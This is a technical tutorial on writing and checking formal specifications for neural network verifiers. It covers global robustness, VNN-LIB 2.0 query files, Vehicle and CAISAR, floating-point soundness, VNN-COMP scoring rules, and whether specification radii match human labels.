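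The condition |x − x′| ≤ ε is still not a box, because the range allowed for x′ depends on x. Boetius and Leue solve this by adding two small auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand instead of training:

```
w → netIn → (x, x′) → two copies of f → (r, r′) → netSat → one number
```

The input w ranges over a box, netIn turns it into the pairs that the precondition allows, and netSat returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the postcondition is true. The relational specification holds if and only if the combined network never returns a negative number. To require that no score change by more than δ when no pixel changes by more than ε, w consists of an image x and a change τ with every τi between −ε and ε:

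```
netIn(x, τ)            =  x  and  min(1, max(0, x + τ))
netSat(x, x′, r, r′)   =  δ − max over j of |rj − r′j|
```

An "and" in a postcondition becomes the smaller of two numbers, and an "or" becomes the larger. Ordinary ReLUs can compute both exactly. Boetius and Leue consider α,β-CROWN a promising verifier for these combined networks, but they report no experiments.

The CAISAR platform of Alberti and colleagues also rewrites specifications about several networks into a form that existing verifiers accept. This was necessary because VNN-LIB, the standard language for verifier specifications, could refer to only one network before version 2.0.

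Joining two copies of a network can make verification much harder. Doubling the number of ReLUs squares the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. The precondition also tends to cover the whole input range. Many ReLUs are always active or always inactive within a small box around one image, which makes them easy to analyse, but few stay that way across all images.

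Seshia and colleagues write that, in theory, two-safety properties are not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for global robustness handled at most tens.

Bounding each copy separately also loses the connection between them. Over all two-pixel images, the score A lies between 0 and 1 in both copies, so these bounds alone allow the two scores to differ by as much as 1. But if no pixel changes by more than 0.01, x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.02. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so A also changes by at most 0.02.

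Newer methods therefore follow the differences from layer to layer. If W and V are the weights of the same layer in two networks, then

```
W·x − V·x′  =  W·(x − x′) + (W − V)·x′
```

In an equivalence specification, both networks receive the same input, so the first term is 0 in the first layer. For two runs of one network, W = V, so the second term is 0 in every layer.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the problem into cases by whether the difference between the two copies' inputs to a ReLU is positive or negative. On 817 problems from ACAS Xu and three kinds of image classifier, this method solved more problems in less time than methods that divide by a single copy's ReLUs. The method can still fail to prove a true specification.

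### Why robustness for all pairs of images fails

Global robustness extends local robustness from one image to all of them:

```
{ |x − x′| ≤ ε }  r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)  { class(r) = class(r′) }
```

A classifier that uses two or more labels cannot meet this specification for any ε above 0 if its inputs form a connected set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose an image p has the label A and an image q has a different label. A straight line from p to q can be divided into equal steps shorter than ε, and the label must change during at least one of them. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, so they form a counterexample.

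If a connected set has a more complicated shape, the straight line might go outside it, but a chain of points in the set, each less than ε from the next, still joins the two endpoints. Otherwise, the points reachable from p by such chains would all be at least ε from the rest of the set, so the set would not be connected.

In the two-pixel network, (0.51, 0.50) has the label A and (0.50, 0.51) has the label B, although each pixel differs by only 0.01. For a smaller ε, a closer pair on opposite sides of the boundary also has different labels. We can also change c = (0.7, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.7) gradually, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by 0.01 at each step. The image is (0.56, 0.54) after 14 steps, (0.55, 0.55) after 15, where the scores tie, and (0.54, 0.56) after 16. The label changes at the 15th or 16th step, depending on the rule for ties.

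The proof does not depend on how the network works, so better training cannot help. It also applies to images stored with 256 grey levels if ε is at least 1/255, because one image can then be changed into any other in steps of one grey level. For a smaller ε, no two different stored images are close enough to compare, so every network meets the specification.

A limit on the scores does not have this problem, because many small changes in a score can add up to a large one without breaking the limit at any step. With δ = 2ε, the two-pixel network meets this limit for all pairs of images. Fukuda and colleagues use this kind of limit and give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions. However, the limit allows a classifier's label to change near a boundary.

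### Requiring agreement only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the comparison of labels but ignore pairs near a boundary. They define the confidence conf(r) as the largest probability after softmax and choose a threshold κ:

```
{ |x − x′| ≤ ε }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ conf(r) > κ  implies  class(r) = class(r′) }
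```

The two-pixel network's confidence at (0.51, 0.50) is only about 50.2%. With ε = 0.1, the difference x1 − x2 can change by up to 0.2, and the network's confidence at a difference of 0.2 is 55.0%. The specification therefore holds with κ = 0.55. It also holds with κ = 0.75, but then it guarantees nothing, because this network's confidence never exceeds 73.1%.

The right threshold depends on how confident the network tends to be. Multiplying both scores by 10 doesn't change any labels but raises the necessary threshold from 55% to 88%.

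To check the specification, Athavale and colleagues joined two copies of the network in Marabou and replaced softmax, which Marabou does not support, with an approximation built from 35 straight segments. By their formula, the approximation can understate a probability by up to 0.01 with two labels, 0.34 with five and 0.51 with ten. A proof for the approximation at a threshold of 0.5 therefore applies to the real network only at thresholds above 0.51 with two labels and above 0.84 with five. With ten labels, the proof does not cover the real network at all, because the threshold would have to be above 1 and no probability can be that high.

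They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, which predict credit risk, income, reoffending and bar exam success. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For the other three, it found proofs above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less.

These three results may be less impressive than they look. The income network has only two labels, so its confidence is never below 0.5, and a threshold just above 0.5 excludes very few people. The walking argument still applies to the rest, so the network may give almost everyone the same answer. Its accuracy is 77%, but a network that always answered "$50,000 or less" would be right for about three quarters of the people in that dataset.

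For fairness, they used the same postcondition but compared people with different values of a protected attribute:

| Network | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| Reoffending | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
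| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

The last proof covers only people for whom the network's confidence is above 99.9%. For gender, the network that predicts reoffending had counterexamples at every threshold.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues reported that the original definition can fail even for networks that seem secure. They introduced a weaker one, which requires agreement only if the network is confident about both images:

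```
{ |x − x′| ≤ ε }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ conf(r) > κ and conf(r′) > κ  implies  class(r) = class(r′) }
```

The weaker definition lowers the necessary threshold from 55.0% to 52.5% for the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1. It lets an attacker turn a confident correct answer into a low-confidence wrong one. This is acceptable if a person reviews every low-confidence answer, but not if a machine acts on the label alone.

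Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks differences between the two runs instead of analysing two separate copies. It handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and up to 561 inputs. Two of the test cases come from systems in use, one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. According to the 2026 paper, the earlier method reached 15 ReLUs, but the 2024 paper describes networks with up to 50 neurons, possibly because "neurons" can include inputs and outputs.

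### Allowing the network to give no answer

The second repair adds a label ⊥, which means "no answer". Boetius and Leue take it from a 2021 paper by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson:

```
{ |x − x′| ≤ ε }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ class(r) = ⊥  or  class(r′) = ⊥  or  class(r) = class(r′) }
```

A network can meet this specification by construction if it applies Leino and Fredrikson's margin test to every image and returns ⊥ whenever the top score leads another by K · ε or less, where K is a limit on how fast score differences can change. The verifier then only has to find a valid K, and with a smaller one the network returns ⊥ for fewer images.

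The two-pixel network has K = 2, so at ε = 0.1 it returns an answer only if the pixels differ by more than 0.2. A walk from A to B must now cross a band of images that get no answer, which is too wide to cross in a single step. The band contains 36% of all two-pixel images, or about 4% if ε is 0.01. On real images, the share without an answer can also be large, as it was for the highway images in EuroSAT.

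The specification doesn't limit how often the network answers ⊥, so a network that always answers ⊥ meets it. An attacker can still push an image into the band, which could stop a system that needs an answer.

If "no answer" means a confidence of at most κ, this postcondition is the same as the weaker confidence-based one from 2026, so TwoSafe's method also applies to this kind of ⊥.

### Comparing fewer pairs of inputs

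One can also change the precondition so that a chain of allowed pairs no longer connects the labels. For the two-pixel network, it could admit only images whose pixels differ by at least 0.25. With ε = 0.1, no allowed pair can then have different labels, so the specification holds. But it does not cover images whose pixels differ by less than 0.25, and its author has to know in advance where the boundary may lie, which nobody knows for photographs.

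In 2024, Athavale and colleagues described two earlier methods, by Khedr and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues, that group inputs by categorical features such as type of employment and compare two people only if they are in the same group. Numbers such as income still form a connected set within each group, so the network must give everyone in the group the same label. The methods also miss pairs of people who differ slightly in a category and receive different labels. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider these methods suitable only for fairness.

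Seshia and colleagues suggest a different restriction, which they call semantic invariance. It divides the inputs into classes that should have the same label, such as all versions of a scene with the car in different positions, and compares inputs only within a class. A chain of comparisons then never leaves its class. For example, a class can consist of an image and its uniformly brighter and darker versions, without clipping:

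```
{ x′ = x + δ,  all pixels between 0 and 1 }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ class(r) = class(r′) }
```

The two-pixel network meets this specification because a brightness change doesn't change its scores. Dependency fairness avoids the impossibility in the same way, since changing only the protected attribute can never turn one applicant into another with a different income. The general definition of fairness that Athavale and colleagues quote also allows the other inputs to differ by up to ε. Under that definition, a chain of small changes can again connect any two applicants who differ only in numerical inputs.

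## Writing the specification as a query for a verifier

A verifier reads a specification from two files. One contains the network, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar training libraries support. The other contains the query, which states the conditions a counterexample must meet.

### Negating the postcondition

A triple with precondition P and postcondition Q is false exactly when

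> there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(x, f(x)) is false.

The query describes an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition, so its author copies the precondition unchanged and negates the postcondition. If the verifier returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no input fits the query and the specification holds. If it returns "sat", it also returns an input that fits, which is a counterexample.

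The convention that "unsat" is the good answer comes from general-purpose logic solvers, which look for values that make a formula true. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, was a subset of the language for those solvers. Cordeiro and colleagues consider it a weakness that authors have to negate their specifications by hand.

### The two-pixel specification as a query

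The specification { |x − c| ≤ 0.1 } r ← f(x) { class(r) = A }, with c = (0.7, 0.4), becomes this file in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

; precondition: each pixel within 0.1 of c
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))

; negated postcondition: B scores at least as much as A
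(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The declaration introduces an input X and an output Y, each an array of two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is the first pixel and Y[1] is the score B. Operators come before the values they apply to, so (>= X[0] 0.6) means X[0] ≥ 0.6. A counterexample must satisfy all five assertions.

The last line treats a tie as a violation. An author who accepts ties because the tie rule picks A would write > instead of >=.

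The user links the name f to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, so the same query still works after the developers retrain the network. Each array must have the same shape in the query as in the ONNX file. Many exported networks take a batch of images as input. For a batch of one, the shape would be [1,2] and the first pixel would be X[0,0].

For every image in this box, A is at least 0.1 and B is 0, so the verifier returns "unsat". For radius 0.2, the bounds become 0.5 and 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.2 and 0.6 for the second. The verifier then returns "sat" and an image such as (0.5, 0.6).

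### A classifier with ten labels

For an MNIST image of a 7, the precondition needs a lower and an upper bound for each of 784 pixels, which makes 1,568 bounds. The postcondition requires the score of 7 to be larger than each of the nine other scores. It fails as soon as one of them catches up, so its negation joins the nine comparisons with "or":

```
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[7])  (>= Y[1] Y[7])  (>= Y[2] Y[7])
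            (>= Y[3] Y[7])  (>= Y[4] Y[7])  (>= Y[5] Y[7])
            (>= Y[6] Y[7])  (>= Y[8] Y[7])  (>= Y[9] Y[7])))
```

The triple fits on one line, but the whole query contains 1,577 comparisons. For a classifier with 792 inputs, Cordeiro and colleagues report a file of a couple of thousand lines. Version 2.0 doesn't shorten such files much, because its assertions have no "for all" and refer to one element of an array at a time. In practice, people generate these files with a script.

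Other postconditions lead to other combinations of "and" and "or". The table assumes ten labels and counts a tie as a violation.

| Postcondition | Condition in the query | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The label is 7 | Some other score is at least the score of 7 | 9, joined by "or" |
| The label is not 7 | The score of 7 is at least every other score | 9, joined by "and" |
| No score moves by more than δ | Some score is more than δ above or below its value at c | 20, joined by "or" |
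| The label is 4 or 9 | Some other score is at least the scores of both 4 and 9 | 8 pairs, with "and" inside each pair and "or" between pairs |

Some verifiers do not accept "or". A single property then has to become several queries, as Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains. The 7 would need nine queries, each with one output comparison. The specification holds only if all nine answers are "unsat", and one "sat" refutes it.

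A verifier that accepts "or" can still handle it incorrectly. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed specifications whose correct answers they could prove in advance. One popular verifier returned "unsat" for specifications that were false, because of a bug in how it handled "or" conditions on the outputs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

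### Common mistakes and the answers they produce

If someone forgets to negate the postcondition, the last line of the two-pixel query becomes (assert (> Y[0] Y[1])). At radius 0.1 the verifier then returns "sat" and might return c itself. Anyone who reads this as a refutation would think a correct network is faulty. Running the network on the returned image reveals the mistake, because the network correctly labels the image A.

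The same mistake is more dangerous for a bad network. Suppose the two scores are swapped, so that every image in the box gets the label B. No image then satisfies the un-negated query, so the verifier returns "unsat". This result could be mistaken for a proof of robustness, even though the network mislabels every image in the box.

Writing "and" instead of "or" in the query for the 7 also produces false proofs. The verifier then searches for an image on which all nine other scores are at least as high as the score for 7, which would put 7 in last place. An image changed slightly so that the network labels it 1, with 7 in second place, does not satisfy this query. The verifier will answer "unsat" for nearly every test image, including many that the network already mislabels.

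This mistake is easy to make because separate assertions must all be true, so nine assert lines have the same effect as one "and". Testing the query on the two-pixel network would not expose the mistake, because that network has only one other label and there is nothing to join.

Writing "or" instead of "and" in the query produces false counterexamples. Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead. The network gives the advisory with the lowest score, so the query must require "clear of conflict" to score no more than each of the four other advisories. With "or", the verifier could return an encounter in which "clear of conflict" scores lower than only one other advisory and the network correctly advises a turn.

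Using the wrong pixel scale can produce either answer. If a network expects values from 0 to 255 but the specification uses bounds between 0 and 1, every image within those bounds is almost completely black, whichever digit it came from, so the network probably gives them all the same label. If that label is 1, the queries for images of a 1 return "unsat" and all the others return "sat". The mistake can't be detected from a single answer, but it can be detected from this pattern across a test set or by looking at a returned image.

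### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 could already express local robustness. It had no network declarations, so names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) criticise four gaps in the earlier version. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It covered only one network with one input array and one output array. Users could not choose a number type. Nobody had defined the mathematical meaning of a query, so nobody could prove that a verifier or a query generator was correct.

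In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in December 2025, together with parsers for C++, Python and Julia. The parsers also check that both sides of a comparison have the same type and that any constant is valid for that type, so a query can't compare a whole-number output with 0.5. Type checking doesn't catch any of the mistakes in the previous section, because each produces a well-formed query.

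Under the formal definition, a query is satisfiable if some choice of input arrays makes every assertion true. Whether an assertion about an output is true depends on what the network computes, but ONNX has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of many image classifiers, in a single sentence with no formula.

Roy and colleagues avoid this problem with a list, which they call a network theory, of what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each network file represents. Filling in the list for a particular version of ONNX completes VNN-LIB's definition, and when a new version is released, only the list has to change. They also wrote the standard in Agda, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, to make sure its parts fit together. But ONNX still has no formal definition,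 even a partial one. A working group has been developing one since 2024 and has not announced a release date.

Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to values inside the network. The two-pixel network computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 before applying ReLU. If the ONNX file stores these two numbers under the name "sums", the author can add a line between the input and output declarations:

```
(declare-hidden Z float32 [2] "sums")
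```

Replacing the query's last assertion with (assert (< Z[0] 0.1)) then checks the intermediate assertion d ≥ 0.1 from the Hoare-style proof. The verifier returns "unsat", so the intermediate assertion holds. The query's author can choose the names X and Y freely, but "sums" must match a name in the ONNX file, so exporting the network again may change that name and break the query.

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. This track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. Some benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. The verifiers could handle most of the 2.0 files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained something they did not support, which again left the number type unspecified. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

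### Two runs of one network

A relational specification needs a declaration for each run. This query checks that brightening only the first pixel never turns an A into a B in the two-pixel network:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [2]))

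; valid pixels; V has a brighter first pixel than X
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))

; negated postcondition: A before the change, not A after it
(assert (> Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (>= W[1] W[0]))
```

The postcondition is "if the first label is A, then the second label is A", so its negation consists of two assertions: the first label is A, and the second is not. The answer is "unsat", because brightening the first pixel only increases x1 − x2.

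The line (equal-to f) means that both declarations use the same ONNX file, not just files that compute the same function. The verifier can then reuse results about one copy for the other. In version 1.0, people had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file, which prevented this reuse and meant that the file they verified was not the one in use.

The name f_copy contains an underscore because Roy and colleagues' grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names. One of their examples uses f-copy, which the grammar doesn't allow.

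For two networks with the same structure but different weights, the author can write isomorphic-to instead. This is useful for comparing a network with its rounded copy. The standard lets the two networks use different number types, but an assertion can't compare values of different types. So the author can't directly require that the scores of a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy stay close, unless the query treats all the values as real numbers.

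### The same property in Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle and CAISAR are languages in which the author writes the triple itself, with "for all" and without a negation. Their software then generates the queries. The two-pixel specification in Vehicle is

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x .
  0.6 <= x ! 0 <= 0.8 and 0.3 <= x ! 1 <= 0.5 =>
  f x ! 0 > f x ! 1
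```

Here x ! 0 is the first pixel and => means "implies". In CAISAR, apart from a few lines that load libraries, the same specification is

```
goal robust:
  let f = Model.read_model "two_pixel.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    (0.6:t) .<= x[0] .<= (0.8:t) ->
    (0.3:t) .<= x[1] .<= (0.5:t) ->
    let r = f @@ x in
    r[0] .> r[1]
```

The expression f @@ x runs the network on x, and -> means "implies".

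Both languages can also apply a specification to a whole data set. Cordeiro and colleagues give a version of local robustness for MNIST in each language. In Vehicle, the specification declares the images and labels as data sets and ε as a parameter, and the user supplies the files and the value of ε on the command line. The specification also defines a valid image and a small change in full. The CAISAR version reads the data set inside the goal and takes most of its definitions from a library.

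A library saves work, but readers then have to look elsewhere for details such as how ties are treated. The Vehicle example uses a strict inequality, which rules out ties, but Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR specification, in which one network passes its output to another, accepts them.

Vehicle includes the size of an array in its type, so it can reject a specification for 28 × 28 images if the network expects another size. CAISAR's types contain no sizes, which is why the example needs the condition has_length. But CAISAR can send a specification to nine verifiers. Vehicle can run only Marabou directly, although it can write VNN-LIB files for other verifiers.

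One property can turn into many queries. For 100 MNIST images with nine competing labels each, there may be up to 900. Vehicle stores them with a plan for combining the answers, then reports whether the original property is true. It also stores a fingerprint of each network and data file, so a later check can detect whether someone has replaced the network since the proof.

Vehicle's manual describes some limits on what a specification can say. A condition can't multiply a variable by itself or by another variable, so a precondition can't set an L2 limit, which requires squaring the pixel changes. A "there is" also can't depend on a "for all", as in "for every score vector there is an image that produces it". Such a statement does not reduce to a search for a single counterexample.

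Generating the queries removes the risk of a wrong negation or a wrong "or". It doesn't correct a wrong pixel scale, because the author still writes the scaling into the specification.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The symbol f in a triple usually stands for a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The triple can therefore hold for either the real-valued function or the deployed network without holding for the other. Rounding can create a counterexample that doesn't exist over the real numbers, and a counterexample over the real numbers may lie between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, so the deployed network can never receive it as an input.

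*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the function SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. Over the real numbers, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The exact value of 1 + 15.00000286 lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up to about 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large, so the result falls.

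Rounding can also affect the bounds in a query. At radius 0.15, the two-pixel specification with the postcondition A ≥ B holds over the real numbers, because the worst allowed image is the tie (0.55, 0.55). But a script that calculates the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic gets about 0.54999995 for 0.7 − 0.15 and about 0.55000001 for 0.4 + 0.15. An image with these two values has a slightly brighter second pixel, so its label is B, and the query becomes satisfiable.

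Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the representable numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different hardware and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so one ONNX file can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

Researchers have used these effects to show that proofs can be wrong for the network that actually runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found cases where two verifiers gave false guarantees because of rounding. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, by Zombori and colleagues, showed that someone can design a network so that rounding inside the verifier leads to a wrong answer (cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under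 Floating-Point Execution*, 2026). A complete verifier should always reach the right answer if it has enough time.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier solves only part of the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, accept that a verifier can calculate correct bounds on the exact, real-valued output, but the deployed network's rounded output may lie outside those bounds. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of the operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. They also argue that bounding the outputs of deployed networks takes much more computation.

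These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding changes the label an ordinary network assigns. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. For ordinary networks, the risk from rounding is greatest when a specification barely holds, as at a radius just below 0.15 in the two-pixel example.

One alternative is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11%, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the remaining 86%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

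### Permission to use real numbers

Many existing verifiers treat every network as a function on real numbers. Under VNN-LIB 2.0, this would be an error for the two-pixel query above, because its type is float32. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers, so they added a type called real. The author replaces float32 with real in both lines:

```
(declare-input  X real [2])
(declare-output Y real [2])
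```

Using `real` explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, and the query's author accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. A query that uses `real` must use it for all its values. The `real` and `float32` versions of the file differ in only two words, but an "unsat" result for the `float32` version gives a stronger guarantee about the deployed network. Version 1.0 could not express this difference.

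### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a reported counterexample is valid. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs violated a specification on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one.

A tolerance on the inputs changes the specification. Suppose the two-pixel specification has a radius of 0.14996. The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.3 − 2 × 0.14996 = 0.00008, which is positive, so the specification holds. If the judges let each pixel exceed its bounds by 0.0001, the effective radius is 0.15006. They would then accept the image (0.54994, 0.55006), which has the label B, as a counterexample. One verifier could prove the specification and another could refute it, and the judges would have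 to accept both answers.

Ladner and colleagues describe new rules for 2026, which require a counterexample's input to satisfy the query exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX files, and ignore any outputs the verifier reported. If the recomputed outputs satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample counts as correct. If they satisfy it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate category. The verifier still gets full points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise other verifiers for answering "unsat". The penalty for a wrong answer is 150 points, while a correct answer earns only 10.

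In the two-pixel example, the image (0.55004, 0.54996) lies in the box of radius 0.14996. Its scores are A = 0.00008 and B = 0, so it misses the query's condition B ≥ A by less than 10⁻⁴. The new rules still give full points both to a verifier that returns this image and to one that proves the specification, although these answers contradict each other. However, the image no longer counts as evidence against the proof.

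A verifier's own tolerances can also produce false counterexamples. Troxell and colleagues calculated the largest radius at which some specifications hold, then set the radius to 99.9% of that value. Several verifiers returned "sat" even though the specifications were true.

The organisers acknowledge that their rules are a compromise. Using one version of ONNX Runtime makes their judgements reproducible, but its outputs are rounded too, so a borderline counterexample could get a different result in another program. The effect of the tolerance depends on the scale of the scores. If the two-pixel network multiplied both scores by 10, (0.55004, 0.54996) would miss the condition by 0.0008 and count as an incorrect answer.

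## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A query can be free of all these mistakes and still state the wrong requirement. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a forty-year-old example about a computer controlling a chemical reactor. The requirement was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant variables such as the reactor's temperature and pressure. The programmers thought it meant the values that the software sets, such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened this valve. The computer left the valve setting unchanged, and the reactor overheated.

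The program met the specification as the programmers understood it, so a verifier could have proved it correct. Asking the engineers about a concrete case, such as what should happen if a fault occurs while the valve is open, would have exposed the misunderstanding.

The same test works for a network. The author of a specification can pick some inputs that the precondition allows, work out what the postcondition requires for each, and show the results to people who know what the network is for. With image classifiers, two faults to look for are a precondition that allows images that should have a different label and one that leaves out images the network will be given in use.

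### Allowed images with a different true label

Suppose that people label a two-pixel image A when its first pixel is brighter and B when its second is, so the two-pixel network always agrees with them. Local robustness at radius 0.2 around c = (0.7, 0.4) still fails, with the counterexample (0.5, 0.6). The specification requires the label A for this image, but the correct label is B, which the network gives. A network that always answers A meets the specification but mislabels this image. Any network that meets a specification that is too strong in this way must make mistakes.

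Images that are truly B make up only about 3% of this box. A random sample of 20 images from it has a slightly better than even chance of containing no B images. In a box with 784 dimensions, the share can be far smaller, so the test has to search for the allowed images most likely to have changed their label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) ran such a search on MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image, such as an 8, their program shifted, rotated, slanted and resized the training images with other labels and picked the closest result, such as a 3. It then altered the 8 to resemble this 3.

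For changes measured by L0 distance, the program grouped the pixels that differed by more than 0.5 into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. Some clusters turn the 8 into a 3, while others only make it look more like that particular 3. A generative network scored the results, which helped the program leave out unnecessary clusters. The program changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. For L∞ distance, it moved each pixel towards the target digit by at most 0.3.

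Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of those who saw an image agreed on a label.

| Images (100 of each) | Agreed on a new label | Agreed on the original label | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Altered, L0 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| Altered, L∞ radius 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

Jacobsen and colleagues also report success rates of 55% and 21%, apparently counting an image as changed if the most common answer was a new label. So at a radius that researchers commonly use for MNIST, at least 14 of 100 boxes contained an image that people read as a different digit. The true number may be higher because the program produced only one image per box. Such images also exist in boxes where a network has been proven robust, so the network is certain to give the old label to a digit that people read differently.

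The study's figures only partly support its further conclusion that training for robustness makes networks worse on these images. On the L0 images that people relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new labels 54% of the time and a network designed to tolerate L0 changes matched them 38% of the time, a difference of about nine images. Another robust design reached 58%. On the relabelled L∞ images, the ordinary network and almost all the robust ones were wrong every time. The human labels matter more to someone writing a specification than this comparison does, because they show that the box is too large whichever network one verifies.

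The same paper gives an extreme example that needs no training. A classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If a digit consists of pure black and pure white pixels, no change smaller than 0.5 to any pixel affects the result, so local robustness holds at radius 0.49 whatever the rest of the network computes. But someone can add strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1 until it looks like a 4 to a person, and the classifier's output will stay the same because its first step erases the strokes.

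A label check can approve a radius that is much too large if its images come from an ordinary attack, which chooses pixels to mislead a network rather than to change what people see. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at digits altered by such an attack. Up to a distortion of 14.29%, or about 112 of the 784 pixels, they named the right digit 90% of the time, only slightly less often than for unaltered digits. Jacobsen and colleagues later used a program that chose pixels to change what people see, and it changed the digit about half the time with 25 pixels.

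### The usual radius for photographs

Both of those studies used handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual radius of 8/255. Their best network correctly classified 74% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. After inspecting the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it, they judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label.

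They estimate that the original label is wrong for roughly 10% of attacked images, so people would score only about 90% on this test. Their projections for larger networks and more training data level off at about the same score. A network that scored well above 90% would have to disagree with people on some images.

The estimate is rough because only three people judged the images, all from the research team. It may also understate how many boxes are faulty. The attacks searched for images that fool one network, and a search aimed at changing what people see might find bad images in other boxes.

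Some CIFAR-10 images, however, are hard to label even before anyone alters them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares the official labels with a second set that records how much people disagree, and finds a few test images whose official label is wrong. A label check therefore needs unmodified images as a baseline, like those Jacobsen and colleagues mixed in.

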